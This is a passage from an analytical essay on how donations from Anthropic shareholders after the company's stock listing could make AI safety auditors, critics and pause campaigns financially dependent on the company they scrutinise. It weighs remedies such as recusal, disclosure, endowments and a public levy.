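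| $87.64 (close on 23 November) | $74 billion | $70 billion | $118 billion | $262 billion |

Each $1 change in the share price changes the value of the pledges by about $3 billion. At the first public trade, priced at $111.50, the pledges would have been worth about $334 billion, so they lost some $72 billion in value over the first three trading days.

The best-known estimate of what this might mean for charity predates the listing. In May 2026 Nan Ransohoff, who works at the payments company Stripe, estimated that Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. Donors would give away $37 billion a year if they spent 10 percent of that annually. Berger rounded the figures up to $400 billion and $40 billion, and said the OpenAI Foundation held roughly half of the assets. He compared the annual sum to five Gates Foundations, though it is less than a tenth of what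 Americans already give to charity each year.

Both inputs to the estimate could easily be wrong. At 5 percent a year, the minimum for an American private foundation, $400 billion would produce $20 billion a year. At the 1 to 1.5 percent that Reich said rich people in earlier booms had tended to give, it would produce at most $6 billion. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told Pollard that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". But Reich also thought the estimate could be far too low, because people who expect AGI within ten years have a strong reason to spend quickly.

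Donors can also delay giving without breaking a promise. Many will probably use donor-advised funds, which give them an immediate tax deduction but have no deadline for passing the money to a charity. Reich called these funds a scandal. Berger was less worried because he understood that they pay out around 20 percent a year on average. Reich answered that some people could still leave their accounts untouched for a lifetime, despite that average.

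Little of the money is available to donate yet. Dina (2026) reported in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* that employees could sell 10 percent of their shares on the first day. Many must wait until spring to sell or give away most of the rest, and the founders may have to wait up to a year.

Nobody knows how much will go to AI safety. Anthropic's announcement of its fund mentions workers who lose out to AI, large gifts to traditional non-profits and payments to particular groups of people. The Treasury secretary has said that one of the founders plans to donate to a children's savings programme named after President Trump. Still, less than 5 percent of $40 billion would match the total philanthropists were expected to give to AI safety in 2026.

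Safety groups that use this money to expand will also depend on two share prices. Stan (2026) made a similar point in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, before Anthropic listed. If an AI disaster frightened investors and share prices fell, the people best placed to investigate it could lose funding.

### How a donor's shares create a conflict

Suppose an Anthropic engineer owns shares worth $10 million and pledges half of them to charity. She has worked there long enough for the company to add three shares for each one she pledges, so charities stand to receive $20 million. (The matching rate is real, but the sums are invented.) A non-profit then asks her to help pay for an independent test of Anthropic's next model. If the results knocked 10 percent off the share price, she would lose $500,000 and her charities would lose $2 million.

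Her pledge has therefore made the conflict larger in one respect. It has also made the conflict easier to excuse, because she can tell herself that she is protecting children from malaria. Selling the shares when the rules allow it would remove the financial conflict, but her friends and career would still be at Anthropic.

The Public Benefit Fund depends even more on growth. Anthropic's board may give it another 2 percent of the company's shares for every 50 percent rise in value above a baseline, which TechCrunch reports is the offer price. If the share price reached $124.50 and the board added the full amount, the fund would own 7 percent of a company worth 50 percent more, and its stake would rise from $70 billion to about $148 billion.

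A single audit would rarely move the share price of a company this big, but a strict new law or a finding that delayed an important model could. If the share price fell by one dollar, the loss to charity on paper would exceed a year of philanthropic spending on AI safety. A donor who likes expected-value calculations could conclude that an effective critic of Anthropic does more harm than good. But the calculation would have to leave out any disaster the critic might prevent, because nobody can measure that.

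Technical research is much less exposed to this conflict than some other kinds of work, because AI companies want that research too. Anthropic says it keeps its safety and interpretability research inside the company because the work has both public benefit and "for-profit value".

Audits are more exposed to donors' financial interests. A favourable audit reassures customers and regulators, so shareholders have good reason to pay for audits in general, but also to prefer an auditor who rarely finds anything alarming. A report that criticises a company by name has no such commercial use to that company.

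Campaigns for a pause are the most exposed to donors' ties to AI companies, since success would stop Anthropic from developing its next product. They also can't expect help from the Public Benefit Fund, because Anthropic has ruled out using the fund's Anthropic shares for lobbying or political giving. That rule is sensible for a company-owned fund, but Anthropic can still fund politics in other ways, and it has given Public First Action $40 million so far this year. So the company can support the safeguards it favours, while campaigners for a pause have to find money elsewhere.

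A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum predicted that Anthropic money would go to large numbers of technical researchers who wouldn't "rock the boat", and that people who consider Anthropic reckless would be pushed out. The writer he was replying to broadly agreed about where the money would go, and urged individual donors to support lobbying instead.

### Predictions that could test the worry

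Another forum writer based predictions for the next five years on this concern. The writer predicted that money from Anthropic shares would come to supply more than 40 percent of the funding for AI safety non-profits, and that groups whose published work recommends binding limits on AI developers would grow more slowly than the field as a whole. The writer also expected the budget of METR, the tester that helped investigate OpenAI, to grow more slowly than those of evaluators closer to Anthropic, unless governments or other outside donors made up the difference.

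The writer also said it would count against the theory if, by then, more than half of the money came from outside the industry and safety groups' findings had led to binding constraints on Anthropic.

These predictions are useful, though the writer admits that none is decisive. The 40 percent threshold measures dependence, and the field could exceed it without any grantee holding back. Slow growth among groups that want binding limits would be more worrying. But some donors sincerely think those groups are wrong, and private foundations face legal limits on paying for lobbying.

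Comparing how the same donors treat criticism of different companies would be more informative. If Anthropic shareholders paid for tough reports on OpenAI but turned down equally good ones on Anthropic, neither the law nor a general dislike of tough reports could explain the difference. This test would require knowing which applications the donors had rejected.

### The critics of 2025 and 2026

In early 2025 the usual complaint was still that the field relied too heavily on one funder, Good Ventures. Ben Todd of 80,000 Hours wrote that many AI safety organisations got about 80 percent of their budgets from it, and called this "an extreme degree of centralisation". As Anthropic's stock market listing approached, the argument shifted to where the money came from.

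The second forum writer described a loop. Effective altruists decided that AI safety was a top priority, and some of them joined AI companies and grew rich. They are now likely to give to organisations that other effective altruists recommend, including some that evaluate those companies. Nobody planned this, and everyone in the loop could be sincere. A commenter added that Anthropic had partly selected for these beliefs when hiring.

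The obvious objection is that Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees won't all think alike, and some may even give to campaigns for a pause. The writer raised this objection too, and answered that the loop requires only enough donors leaning the same way to shape the field. That is plausible for people who share an employer, friends, financial advisers and a large holding in one company, but it is still a guess, since most of them haven't given the money away yet.

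In Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026), Jacob Davis makes the broader charge that the movement's principles have come second to building "a playground and safety net" for a small, privileged group. He cites Coefficient's 2025 grants as evidence. Of roughly $840 million, nearly $490 million went to long-term and existential risks, overwhelmingly AI safety, compared with about $150 million for global health and development.

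On those figures, 58 percent of the money went to long-term risks. However, Coefficient reported giving just over $1 billion in 2025, so the database Davis used is probably missing some grants, and the share could be below half. Either way, this is a large change for a movement known for funding bednets. His figures also can't show that the money stays within the donors' own circle. A cancer foundation gives most of its money to cancer researchers, but people don't call this self-funding because patients are supposed to benefit. Davis has to show that the public gets little from AI safety research, and he tries to do this using the movement's own criteria.

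Davis argues that AI safety isn't tractable, because nobody has a convincing technical plan for making advanced AI safe, and that a field with a $1.5 trillion company in it can't be neglected. The first argument deserves an answer, although a plan is more likely to appear if somebody looks for one. In the second, he confuses AI with AI safety. Investors bought Anthropic shares because the company sells Claude, and very little of the $1.5 trillion will pay for independent research. Davis is more persuasive when he argues that much technical safety work also improves the products, as training on human feedback did. Shareholders would find such work especially easy to support.

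In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, an AI Frontiers article published on the day Anthropic began trading, Williams (2026) criticises effective altruists for being close to AI companies and too willing to let AI inherit the future. He wants humanists to take the lead. The second criticism is harder to address with funding rules, since someone who owns no shares in AI companies could still welcome a world run by AI.

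Torres warned in September that the listing would bring billions of dollars to effective altruism. Some of the new donors will surely give to its causes, but others may not want the association. According to eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), Dario Amodei now denies any link to the movement. If he and his colleagues give elsewhere, that should ease the concerns of Torres and anyone else who fears that Anthropic's money will capture its critics. But it would hurt any safety group that had already hired people expecting their donations.

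### Replies from the donors

Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna were early investors in Anthropic, and their stake is worth billions of dollars. In early 2025 they transferred it to a non-profit so that they wouldn't profit personally, according to a New York Times story quoted in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026). Moskovitz told the newspaper, "Anthropic and everyone else on the frontier should slow down and stop racing."

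This is the best evidence that a donor with ties to Anthropic can oppose what it does. If the company took Moskovitz's advice, the shares he gave away would probably fall in value. But the couple's spokesman wouldn't name the non-profit, so outsiders can't check whether it still holds the shares or whom it funds. Moskovitz was also already a billionaire, and an engineer whose whole fortune is in Anthropic shares would give up much more by calling for a slowdown.

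When Smith told Berger that some people saw Coefficient as the "Anthropic Foundation", Berger said it definitely wasn't. He said Coefficient tried to be collegial with both companies' donors and didn't have the same personal stake in their rivalry. At the Asterisk debate, he predicted that well under half of the new money would follow the advice of organisations like his.

Berger is right about the present, since most of Coefficient's money still comes from Moskovitz and Tuna. But Smith also reported that Anthropic's executives favour Coefficient, which was on track to give away $2 billion in 2026. If Anthropic shareholders added $1 billion a year to that, they would supply a third of its money. Karnofsky, who used to help run Coefficient, works at Anthropic and is married to its president. Berger could make his denial more convincing by publishing the share of Coefficient's money that comes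 from people with a stake in an AI company.

The growing number of donors also partly addresses this concern. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs a non-profit that funds research on wild animals, told Pollard that effective altruists had learned not to rely too heavily on one funder, and he expected midsize donors to play an outsize role. His own field lost Good Ventures' support in 2024. A thousand donors would disagree about which projects deserve money, so a researcher rejected by one could try others. But if they all held Anthropic shares, a fall in the share price would shrink all their budgets at once, and they would share a reason to avoid harming the company.

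### Remedies and what they cost

Recusal is the usual remedy for a conflict of interest. A grantmaker who owned Anthropic shares, or was married to someone who did, would stay out of decisions about groups that audit or criticise Anthropic. But the field is small. One forum writer, citing a Coefficient grantmaker, estimated that 30 to 60 people in the world seriously evaluate AI safety grants. Strict recusal could exclude many of those who understand the work. And if shareholders recused themselves by not giving to auditors, the auditors would be worse off. It would be better for shareholders to give to a common pool and let people without shares choose the grantees.

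An easier remedy is for donors to publish their holdings in AI companies and for grantmakers to publish how often they reject proposals to scrutinise each company. Donors would lose some privacy, and a few might give less. Disclosure also leaves the incentive in place. Asterisk rightly told its readers that Coefficient funds it, but they still can't tell whether a magazine with other funders would have asked Berger harder questions.

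An independent endowment would do the most for auditors. A donor would make one large gift to trustees with no stake in an AI company, and have no further say. If the trustees spent 5 percent a year, $2 billion would give auditors and watchdogs $100 million annually. That is less than 1 percent of what Anthropic's founders, staff and fund had committed at the price on 23 November. The trustees would need to sell any donated shares promptly, or the auditors' salaries would still depend on the company's success.

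The drawback is that nobody could easily step in if the trustees chose badly. Endowed organisations can also grow complacent, and a fund designed to last forever makes little sense to someone who expects AGI within ten years. The trustees could instead spend the $2 billion over a decade, which would double the annual budget even without investment returns. Somebody also has to choose the first trustees, and the donor would be a poor choice for that job.

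Spreading decisions among many grantmakers would protect unusual ideas better than an endowment run by one board. As Lewars concedes, it would also use up scarce expertise and give a harmful project more chances to find a backer. It would do little about the conflict of interest unless many of the grantmakers had no money in AI companies. An auditor would be better off with twenty Anthropic employees as separate funders than with one, but it would still be wise to have some funders from outside the company.

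Public funding comes closest to what Reich wants, because voters can remove the people in charge of it. Governments also have far more money than even the new philanthropists. But they move slowly, they have struggled to keep AI specialists whom companies pay much more, and a new administration can quickly redirect a government institute. They also have their own conflicts of interest. A government that wants its country to win the AI race, or its army to use the models, may not welcome a report that calls for delay.

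A government could charge AI companies a levy and have an independent public body choose the auditors. The companies would still pay for their own scrutiny, as they would if their shareholders funded it, but they couldn't pick the auditor or stop the payments after a bad report. This would require a law, and the companies would lobby over its terms. Until it passes, auditors will need private money, and the donors with the most to give will increasingly be shareholders in the companies being audited.
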